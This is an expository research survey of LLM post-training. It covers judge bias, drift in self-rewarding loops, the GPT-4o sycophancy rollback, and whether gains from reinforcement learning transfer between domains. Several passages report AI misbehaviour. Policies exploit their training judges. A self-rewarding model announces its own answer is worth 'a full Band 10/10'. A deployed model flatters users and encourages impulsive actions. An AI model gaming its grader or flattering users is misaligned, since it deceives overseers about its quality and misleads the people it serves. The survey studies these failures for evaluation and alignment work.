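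Errors that the judges share can bias the measured rates of exploitation in either direction. If the panel is lenient in the same places as the training judge, it misses some exploitation and the rates are too low. If the panel's members are all too strict in the same places, the rates are too high, and a training judge that resembles the panel looks better than it is. Shared errors cannot explain why the panel's preference reversed when the rubric was removed, since the judges were the same both times.

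Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the reference judge would shift its score curve up or down but could not make the curve fall while the training judge's scores rose. This is true of a constant bias, but a judge that penalises the style the policy is drifting towards could produce that pattern. The responses themselves are better evidence, because a reader can see their faults without relying on any judge. Late in the science run without dropout, the responses all reached the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

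CHERRL also avoids part of the objection, because the researchers chose the worthless feature and could count it with simple text matching. They still needed a model to judge how much the responses had worsened. To check the clean judge, two of the researchers scored samples from 24 training steps by hand, and its scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

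## Drift of the model, the judge and the standard

Drift is movement of the policy, the judge or the standard away from where it began, over repeated training, with no fixed target to correct it. In the rubric experiments, the judge and the criteria stayed the same while the policy changed, so researchers could check at any step whether the responses had come closer to the stated standard. A self-rewarding model lacks a fixed reference of this kind because every update also changes the judge. Unlike reward hacking, which moves training in a definite direction by exploiting a flaw in a given reward, drift need not have a particular direction.

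A small calculation shows how much a fixed target matters. Let $x_t$ be how much more a judge likes ornate prose after $t$ rounds than it did at the start. Each round adds a random change $\varepsilon_t$ with a standard deviation of 1, and a fixed reference undoes a fraction $k$ of the shift so far:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

With no pull back toward the start ($k = 0$), the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of rounds and reaches 20 after 400 rounds. With $k = 0.1$, it levels off at about 2.3. Making each step smaller doesn't have the same effect as this pull. In standard self-rewarding, each round of DPO uses the previous round's model as its reference, so the penalty for moving away from the reference slows the drift but doesn't pull the model back toward the start.

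### A policy that runs out of contrasts

A policy can drift by losing variety, as the fall in entropy under static rubrics showed. In a self-rewarding loop, this also weakens the training signal, because the loop learns from the difference between the model's best and worst responses. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports four rounds of this loop on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4o mini scored the training pairs, and the gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

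The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this matters. For one pair it is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $\hat r$ measures how far training has already separated the two responses. At the start of a round $\hat r$ is zero and the first bracket is 0.5, so the update is not short of weight. The trouble is in the second bracket, which subtracts the direction that makes the rejected response more likely from the direction that makes the preferred one more likely. Wang and colleagues prove that its size is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. When the responses are near-paraphrases, the two directions almost cancel.

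The paper describes the result as a collapse, but its benchmark scores show slower improvement. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 6.0% to 15.7% over the first two rounds, then to 19.7% over the next two.

Their remedy brings in responses from an earlier and a later model:

1. The current model and the starting model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
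2. The current model's best response becomes the preferred one, and the worst of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. If the current model scores one of these above the preferred response, it takes that response's place.
4. DPO then trains the current model on the improved pairs.

| Training | Rounds | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
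| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| Standard self-rewarding | 4 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| With past responses | 4 | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| With past and future responses | 2 | 29.4% | 27.9% |

Two rounds with the future model used about as much computation as four standard ones. Most of the gain came from the past responses, presumably because the current model's worst answers are no longer bad enough to learn from. The benefit was smaller for a 70-billion-parameter model, which had a length-controlled win rate of 38.7%, compared with 35.6% under standard self-rewarding.

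Wang and colleagues call this anchoring, but using the starting model's responses as the rejected ones pushes the model away from its starting point. The method restores the contrast between responses, but the current model still judges which ones are better. Replacing its verdicts with those of a separate 13-billion-parameter judge improved both the standard loop and the new one.

*Questioning the Questions* (2026), by Li, Huang and colleagues, studies models that write their own mathematics questions and train on them. Invalid questions became more common over successive rounds, and a filter that selected questions by how consistently the model answered them increased the proportion of invalid ones. The models also kept rewording the same problem, which a check for similar wording missed. The paper's method uses a frozen copy of the base model to compare pairs of questions, so the test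 of novelty stays the same as the questions change.

Style can also change while variety stays the same. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help developers tell whether a new style spread because the reward favoured it.

### A judge that changes with the policy

When the same model both writes and judges, training it to write can unintentionally change how it judges. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The scores varied with the judge's character, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family.

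Some methods train the judge deliberately. *SERL* (2025) uses one model to write responses and to judge them, and rewards the judge for verdicts that are consistent with one another. This raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.4% to 59.9%. But consistency doesn't guarantee good judgement, since a judge that always picks the longer story is also consistent. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes a related failure on reasoning problems, where a confidently wrong model gives its own mistakes too much reward and training then reinforces them.

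A judge that favours its own writing would make this worse, and researchers have argued for several years about how strong that preference is. A high win rate for a judge's own answers proves little, because they may be the best ones. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, therefore kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

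$$D = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own author}.$$

Rank 1 is best, so a positive $D$ means that the author ranked the answer higher than the others did. The average $D$ was 1.22 places, and $D$ was positive for all eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's $D$ was only 0.97, but it could hardly have been larger, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average. Removing the rubric barely changed the average $D$, which was then 1.26, and showing the authors' names reduced it slightly.

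In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where a judge had written the worse of two answers, then had the same judge compare the pair again with its answer replaced by a similarly poor one from another model. If the judge favours both poor answers equally, it is bad at judging that question. On open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning and other models' inferior answers 32.7%, so only the 4.9-point difference counts as self-preference. The 32-billion-parameter version looked less biased at first, giving its own inferior answers a 22.3% chance, but 11.9 points of that remained after the same correction.

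Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. It explained nearly all of the effect on competition mathematics but less on open-ended tasks, where other language models supplied the labels for better and worse. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that apparent self-preference disappeared under control. Some of its ten judges rated their own work lower than other models' work in the raw scores.

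These findings may be compatible. A model that favours answers with many citations will tend to write such answers and to rank them highly, whichever model wrote them. This would give a large $D$ but little self-preference by Roytburg and colleagues' test. Ansari and colleagues likewise describe an affinity for a kind of output, since the judges were not told which model wrote each answer. Their physician review is incomplete, so nobody can yet say whether the models that wrote the answers or the outside judges were closer to medical opinion.

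In training, a stylistic preference that the judge shares with the model may matter more than favouritism towards the model's own work. All the responses in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so a fixed bonus for them cancels out, but a preference for the model's usual style does not, because some responses are more typical than others. Rewarding the typical ones reduces variety, and the judge never receives the alternatives it would have ranked lower.

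### Sixty runs without a criterion

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) removed the written standard. Zhong used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with 2 billion parameters, for 600 steps. Each step used four new prompts, with sixteen answers to each. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself, such as its feelings or the risks of AI, and others were moral dilemmas.

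After each answer, Zhong had the model rate its own work from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the rating as the reward for the answer. In thirty runs, Zhong asked the model what reward it would give the response. In the other thirty, Zhong told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. The runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but had different random seeds. Zhong rewarded the rating reply only for containing a valid number, so the model was not directly trained to give higher ratings.

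All sixty runs ended differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one type professed love for the universe, and another spoke as a Party loyalist. Some produced strings of hyphenated words. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while trained models gave various names, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. In one run, the model learned to announce that its answer was a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10", which is closer to reward hacking because the model flatters its own grader.

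The untrained model denied being conscious, having feelings or suffering every time Zhong asked. After training, many checkpoints claimed feelings or consciousness, and a few claimed to suffer. But many of them said yes to almost any question, so Zhong also plotted the results without the models that did this too often. The remaining claims are still poor evidence about the model's inner life, because they depended on the random seed.

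The starting ratings suggest how the runs diverged. When Zhong asked the untrained model to grade its answers, it gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9. The ratings carried so little information that many differences within a group were probably due to chance. GRPO still used those differences to update the weights, and the updated model produced the next ratings, so an early chance difference could become a lasting preference.

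The checkpoints were largely self-consistent across questions. This fits what Anthropic calls the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and the assistant is one of them. Self-reward may have moved the model from one of these characters to another.

The experiment shows that leaving out the criterion does not produce a neutral standard. The same model, prompts and instructions led to dozens of different outcomes, so the reward did not determine what the model became. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. The experiment cannot show that results would vary in the same way with a much larger model, or with a model grading stories against a written scale. Repeating the sixty runs with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge would show how much of the variation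 came from changes in the judge. Repeating them with random ratings would show how much came from training on noise.

### A changed standard in ChatGPT

The standard can also be replaced. Shan and Shao warn that updating a rubric together with the policy risks feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator. Trainers can cause a similar change without rewriting any criteria by changing the weight of each part of the reward.

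In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

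OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores two points lower than an honest one on the main signal and three points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the flattering answer scores one point lower overall. If each has 50%, it scores half a point higher, even though its score on each signal is the same as before.

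Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The company relied on the favourable results and completed the release on April 25. It changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

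OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and gave more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This case is relevant because a deployed model moved towards a standard that its developers had not meant to adopt, while still passing the tests they relied on. It differs from a closed self-training loop because the rewards came from users and several other sources, the model did not set its own standard, and the problem appeared after one update.

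### Telling refinement from drift

A standard can change for the better. For example, a judge that starts to detect plagiarised plots has improved, even though its verdicts no longer match its earlier ones. Trainers need some way to distinguish such improvement from drift.

A trainer could keep a frozen copy of the earlier judge and measure how often the new one agrees with it. Agreement measures how far the judge has moved, but a judge that agrees more can be less accurate. Suppose the earlier judge picks the better of two stories 70% of the time. A new judge that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the old ones, agrees with it on only 66% of pairs. Another new judge that repeats all the old mistakes and adds enough to lower its accuracy to 60% agrees on 90%. A trainer who selected for agreement would keep the worse judge. The comparison is still useful for detecting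 that the judge has changed, provided both judges score the same stored responses, so that changes in the policy do not affect the result.

Agreement with outside people is better evidence because it adds information that the loop did not produce. In the original self-rewarding experiment, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose slightly over two rounds, which is a reason to call that change refinement. But the GPT-4o update also passed a test with real users. Their immediate reactions were a poor guide to what the developers wanted, and the expert testers' unease was a better one. People's standards can also shift as they read more of a model's output. To check for this, trainers could use readers who are new to the model and mix in old responses to see whether the same text now gets different grades. If the readers disagree, trainers still have to decide whose standard the judge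 should follow.

A third test is whether the earlier judge would accept the reasons for the change. Suppose a new judge starts to reward answers to the bicarbonate question that advise repeating the blood test before giving more bicarbonate. The earlier judge overlooked this advice, but it already gave credit for avoiding overcorrection, and repeating the test helps avoid it. If the earlier judge changes its verdict after reading this explanation, the new criterion probably extends the old standard. If the only reason given is that recent answers usually contain the advice, the standard is changing to match the policy's output.

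Because language models can accept bad reasons, trainers should also give the earlier judge an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict. A judge that accepts both arguments, like Zhong's models that said yes to nearly everything, provides no evidence. Trainers should also ask the original judge as well as the most recent one, because a series of small, acceptable changes can end at a standard the original would reject. An improvement may fail the test only because nobody can explain it, in which case the verdicts of outside readers should count for more.

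## Whether gains carry over to other kinds of task

Outside readers can tell trainers whether a model's stories have improved, but not whether the same training improved its medical advice. Researchers use the word "generalises" for at least six different situations, and evidence about one is often of little use for judging the others.

| Sense | What is new in the test | Evidence that bears on it |
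| --- | --- | --- |
| New prompts | The prompts, with the same kind of task and the same judge | Scores on prompts kept out of training |
| New judge | The person or model that scores the responses | Verdicts of reference judges and human readers |
| New domain | The subject or the kind of task | Mathematics scores after training on chat, and the reverse |
| Harder work | Tasks on which the supervisor makes many mistakes | Strong models trained by weak supervisors |
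| Same recipe elsewhere | The task, after a fresh round of training | Repetitions of a method in another field, such as the fiction curriculum applied to health questions |
| Spreading dispositions | Situations unrelated to the training task | Tests for misconduct in models that learned to exploit a reward |

### New prompts under the same judge

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the questions and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria for each. The Llama model received only the question, while the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also received the rubric and the source passage.

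The model learned something that applied beyond the training questions. On questions kept out of training, it earned 26.1% of the available reward before training and 71.7% afterwards. A copy fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents earned 41.8%.

Testing on new prompts can detect memorised answers but is poor at detecting reward hacking, because a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on new prompts as on old ones. Mahmoud and colleagues measured a policy on test prompts and found that it increasingly exploited its judge. Bhattarai and colleagues used the same judge for training and testing and had no human check, so nobody knows how much of the 45.6-point gain would remain under a different judge. The medical rubric experiments showed that changing the judging instructions can even reverse the preference for a trained model.

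For tasks with answer keys, new prompts may also be too easy a test. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training split scored about as well on its test split as models trained on the test split itself, including on medical and logic questions. It concludes that an ordinary split between training and test problems may no longer show how well these models generalise.

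### Better answers or more readable ones

Bhattarai and colleagues also used four tests with answer keys, which a lenient judge cannot inflate.

| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (a harder subset of GPQA Main) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

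They suggest that the science scores rose most because the training questions were also scientific. But the starting model did no better on GPQA than guessing among the four options. It may have had almost no useful knowledge, or the scoring program may have failed to read some of its answers. The gains come from a single training run, and the gain on school arithmetic is within sampling error.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how often a change of format is mistaken for transfer. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B ended its response to a question about a runner's average speed with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained on mathematics gave the same answer but put the letter B in a box, as mathematics training requires. A scoring program that reads only boxed answers marks the first response wrong and the second right.

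Lyu scored the same outputs twice, once with programs copied from public code and once with a program that reads an answer in either form. Under the second scoring, the gain from training on 500 science questions fell from 30.6 points to 9.8. The average gain over 46 comparisons on three multiple-choice tests fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the apparent transfer was a change in answer format. The share was 77% when language models were used to read the full responses.

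The problem is not universal, since almost none of the gain came from format in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained another way. Lyu also applied some of the programs to tests their developers don't use them for, so the 82% is not an estimate for published scores. It is still a good reason to suspect a large gain that starts from a score at or below chance.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

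Comparing RLVR on mathematics with RLHF on chat changes both the prompts and the reward, so it cannot show which caused a difference. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training, on 5,000 prompts per run, and kept the other settings nearly identical.

The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects with reference answers, ordinary chat requests, or mixtures of these. The reward came either from a verifier that compared final answers or from an 8-billion-parameter preference reward model that was not given reference answers. The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores below are length-controlled win rates, and HumanEval is a programming test.

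| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA-Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Preference model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 45.5 | 47.8 |
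| Half mathematics, half chat | Preference model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Only 4.4% of the chat-trained model's training prompts were mathematical, yet it solved just three fewer of the 500 MATH-500 problems than the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. Conversation scores varied far more. They stayed at 35.1 or below with a verifier, whatever the prompts, but rose steadily with the preference model as the prompts became more open-ended.

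The rewards explain much of this asymmetry. A verifier gives correct solutions the same reward whether they are clear or messy, so it does not reward good writing. A preference model does distinguish them, but solutions to competition problems differ mainly in whether they are right, which leaves few other differences to reward. Replacing the verifier with the preference model therefore raised conversation scores by 4.4 points with mathematics prompts and by 12.7 with questions from many subjects. Yin and colleagues suggest that the preference model also improved performance in mathematics because it had learned something about correctness from people's choices.

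The mathematics-trained model still improved at conversation, from 4.3 to 29.9. Some of that gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding user requests, the untrained model hit the length limit on 25.6% of its responses, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics. When Yin and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3. Training on chat prompts with the preference model raised it to 35.1.

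Format affects the other columns too. Yin and colleagues checked the errors on MATH-500 and found that nearly all of the improvement came from better reasoning. They did not do this for code, where the evidence for better reasoning is weaker. After one pass through the mathematics prompts, the model's HumanEval score had dropped from 58.5 to 7.3, and after four more passes it was 81.1. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format.

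### Length, style and a second judge

The chat-trained model's median answer on AlpacaEval was 729 tokens long, compared with about 440 for the verifier-trained models. The AlpacaEval scores already correct for length. On Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model still led the mathematics-trained one by 77.0 to 62.8 after correction for both length and formatting.

These scores came from one judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the models in the same order, but the chat-trained model's lead on AlpacaEval fell from 31.3 points to 13.0. Part of that drop is because Gemini gave every model a low win rate, which leaves less room for differences. Measured by the odds of winning, the chat-trained model's advantage fell from 3.7 times to 2.9 times on AlpacaEval and proportionally more on Arena-Hard, from 2.1 times to 1.4. The improvement holds under both judges, though Qwen's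 scores probably overstate its size, and no human readers compared the answers.

Gains can also fade when training continues on a different kind of task. After the chat stage, training on mathematics with a verifier lowered the conversation score from 61.2 to 52.2. With the two stages reversed, the model scored 83.2 on MATH-500, the highest of any 4-billion-parameter run, and 48.8 on conversation.

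The pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter model, but all the models were small and the runs were short, with 60 rounds of sampling. That may be too few for a policy to find and exploit the preference model's mistakes. Yin and colleagues repeated only one configuration with a new random seed, and its GPQA-Diamond score moved by four points, so most of the differences on that benchmark could be chance. The preference model had learned from a large collection of human choices, so the result is evidence that outside judgements about chat can improve a model's mathematics, but it does not show that the model's own judgements would do the same.

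*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) supports the result for open-ended tasks. It also used a reward model on chat prompts, with models that reasoned before answering, and reported gains in chat and creative writing for both Llama and Qwen.

### A study that found little transfer

The results were less hopeful in *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025; ICLR 2026), which compared 18 released models with the models they were built from, using 16 tests of mathematics, code, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains each model had been trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

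The results vary widely between models. Three models lost more than 23 points outside their training domains, and without them the average change there is a gain of 1.3 points. The median is still a loss of about 2.5 points, so a few outliers do not account for the whole result. But eight of the 18 models also got worse in their own domains, so they had no gains to carry over.

Their controlled experiment is more informative. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on a stronger model's reasoning, on 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and code but got worse at questions about medicine, law and finance. The copy trained on code also got worse at those questions. The third copy, trained on questions from other subjects, improved at mathematics but got worse on the tests closest to its own training.

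Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and code both involve fixed logical steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing loosely connected facts. Their results mostly agree with those of Yin and colleagues where the two experiments overlap.

| Training and test | Yin and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, tested on code | +24.4 (HumanEval) | Better |
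| Mathematics, tested on knowledge | 0.0 (GPQA-Diamond) | Worse |
| Other subjects, tested on mathematics | +6.0 (MATH-500) | Better |
| Other subjects, tested on knowledge | −4.5 (GPQA-Diamond) | Worse |
| Chat with a preference model, tested on mathematics | +7.6 (MATH-500) | Not tested |

The first four rows use verifiers. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the choice of domains. Yin and colleagues did not test on law or finance, and Hu and colleagues did not test on open-ended conversation or train with a preference model.

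Differences between the starting models explain some of the rest. A model without instruction training has more to gain from any training that teaches it to answer properly. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the four runs by Yin and colleagues changed MATH-500 scores by between −1.0 and +4.2 points, far less than with the Qwen base models. When Hu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points at mathematics and 1.4 on other tasks, whereas the distilled Qwen model, trained on the same data, lost 1.8 on other tasks.

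Training length may also matter. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains inside and outside the training domain grew during training before levelling off, so a short run can make transfer look better than a long one would.

In their measurements, a model trained on finance fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. In its standard form, PubMedQA has three possible answers, so guessing would score about a third. A score near 3% suggests that the scoring program could not read most of the answers, so the drop is weak evidence about medical reasoning. Format can create false losses as well as false gains. Someone would have to rescore the saved outputs using Lyu's method to find out how much of the negative transfer is real.

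Other experiments differ on which domains help which. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that mathematics training helped every other domain tested, with the largest gain, 25.9 points, on general reasoning. Training on other domains had neutral or negative effects on most targets. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that each training domain had its own pattern of gains. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), agents that had practised only debugging and system tasks also improved at data and numerical tasks. But a SpyRL model trained on mathematics wrote worse stories. No rule yet predicts from these results how training in one domain will affect another.

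Studies agree more that reinforcement learning harms performance on other tasks less than supervised fine-tuning does. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned their base model on 5,000 written conversations, and its MATH-500 score fell from 71.6 to 46.2. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning for mathematics lowered scores on six general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged.

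### Eight problems and wrong labels

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They studied training with few problems, with wrong answer keys and with no answer keys.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on only eight mathematics problems. They recorded when the training reward first reached 99% of its maximum and how much the model had improved on other problems by then.

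| Model | Steps to reach maximum reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on hard science questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

The Llama model learned the eight answers fastest and improved least on other problems. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it mostly memorised the answers, while the Qwen models found methods that also worked on other problems.

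The same difference appeared when the researchers replaced some correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text. With majority votes as the reward, only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics made lasting gains. Confidence rewards led to collapse in every setting.

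The Llama model memorised even though its responses stayed more varied than Qwen's, which suggests that too little exploration was not the cause. It lacked faithfulness, which the researchers define as reasoning that supports the final answer. A language-model judge found that many of its correct mathematics answers did not follow from anything in the working, but the verifier still rewarded them.

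Rahman and colleagues tested whether they could fix this by changing how the base Llama model was trained before reinforcement learning. They trained some copies on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned every copy on about 43,500 problems, using the full reasoning for some copies and only the final solution for others. In reinforcement learning with eight problems or with majority votes, only copies fine-tuned on full reasoning improved substantially. Those that had also been trained on the extra text did best in all three weak settings.

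This is good evidence that preparation determines how much a model can gain from a weak reward. The evidence that faithfulness is the cause is weaker, because worked solutions also teach a model to write more steps and check its results. Reaching the maximum reward quickly also doesn't always predict smaller gains on tests. On graph puzzles, a Llama model reached its maximum reward after 29 training steps and a Qwen model after 150, yet Llama gained more on one of the two tests, 10.1 points against 8.3. On the other test, Llama gained 1.8 points and Qwen gained 19.8.

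### Drawing out an ability or creating one

Eight problems contain too little mathematics to explain a 30-point gain on MATH-500, so the model must already have had most of the necessary ability. This could also explain why the chat-trained model improved at mathematics and why the Qwen models improved with random rewards.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls training "elicitation" if it only makes the model more reliable at behaviour it could already produce, and "creation" if it lets the model produce new behaviour. A higher score does not show which of the two has happened.

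Researchers usually try to tell them apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 3% of the time has an 86% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises by 57 points but pass@64 rises by only 14. A large gain in pass@1 that mostly disappears when the model gets many attempts therefore suggests that training drew out an ability the model already had. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model learned to solve 29 arithmetic problems that it had got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. Before this training, the model had solved all 29 at least once when it made 64 random attempts at each.

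An even smaller intervention can raise accuracy about as much as training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's response and let it write the rest. When Olmo-3-7B had to begin with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. In a separate training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of that opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

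Starting a response with "Okay" improves accuracy because of what usually follows the word in training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced it with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained the model. Accuracy for responses that began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

If two tokens can produce most of the gain, many different rewards could do so too, provided they favour careful, complete answers. That would explain why the prompts and rewards made so little difference to MATH-500 scores in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. If so, gains should also fail to carry over to tasks for which the base model has no ability to draw out. Qwen's weak results on graph puzzles fit this prediction, as does the lack of improvement on knowledge questions after mathematics training.

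Gains from eliciting existing abilities can still carry over to new domains. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested 20 released models, all trained on competition mathematics, against their starting models on mathematics and physics problems. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and "reach", the net gain from problems that the other model got wrong in all eight attempts. For 16 of the models, the starting model usually finished in time, and all 16 became more reliable at physics after training, by about three points on average. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any test set, and of the 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, about five held up on closer checking.

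Some results also suggest that training can create new abilities. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information and answer questions. After three rounds, its best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in sixteen. The starting model might have caught up with more attempts, since a model that succeeds 3% of the time would fail all sixteen 61% of the time. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while the usual fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning mostly sharpened what the model could already do.

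The clearest cases come from artificial tasks, where researchers know what the model has seen. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an earlier experiment in which models learned two functions, $f$ and $g$, but were never taught the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught them to combine functions, and the skill transferred to new settings. In Qu's own experiments with three small models, some knew every step but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution, so no attempt earned a reward. After a little direct teaching on combinations, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

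Qu therefore proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution in many attempts and whether it can perform each step separately. If it can do both, a later gain is probably elicitation. If it can perform the steps but never combines them, success after training is evidence of learning. If it lacks some of the steps, reinforcement learning is unlikely to help until someone teaches it those steps.

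Yin and colleagues' results do not settle whether chat training does more than elicit ability the model already had. On 90 recent competition problems, the chat-trained model led the untrained one by 4.0 points with one attempt and by 3.4 points with 32, which suggests that it does. But on the newest 30 problems, the untrained model was ahead with 32 attempts, 36.7% to 26.7%, a difference of three problems. Comparison runs with a random reward and with a fixed opening would show how much of the MATH-500 gain depended on the preference model.

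Stories can't be scored as pass or fail, so researchers could instead have readers pick the best of 64 stories from the starting model and the best of 64 from the trained one, then compare the two. If readers liked them equally, training probably made good stories more frequent without extending what the model could write. Even then, someone who asked for a single story would get a better one.

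## Improvement on work the supervisor cannot reliably check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task hard to supervise if it has no clear criteria and people systematically misjudge the results. Recognising a bus in a photograph does not qualify, because people do it well even without written criteria. Research is harder to judge. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, despite a lack of evidence. They abandoned it only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

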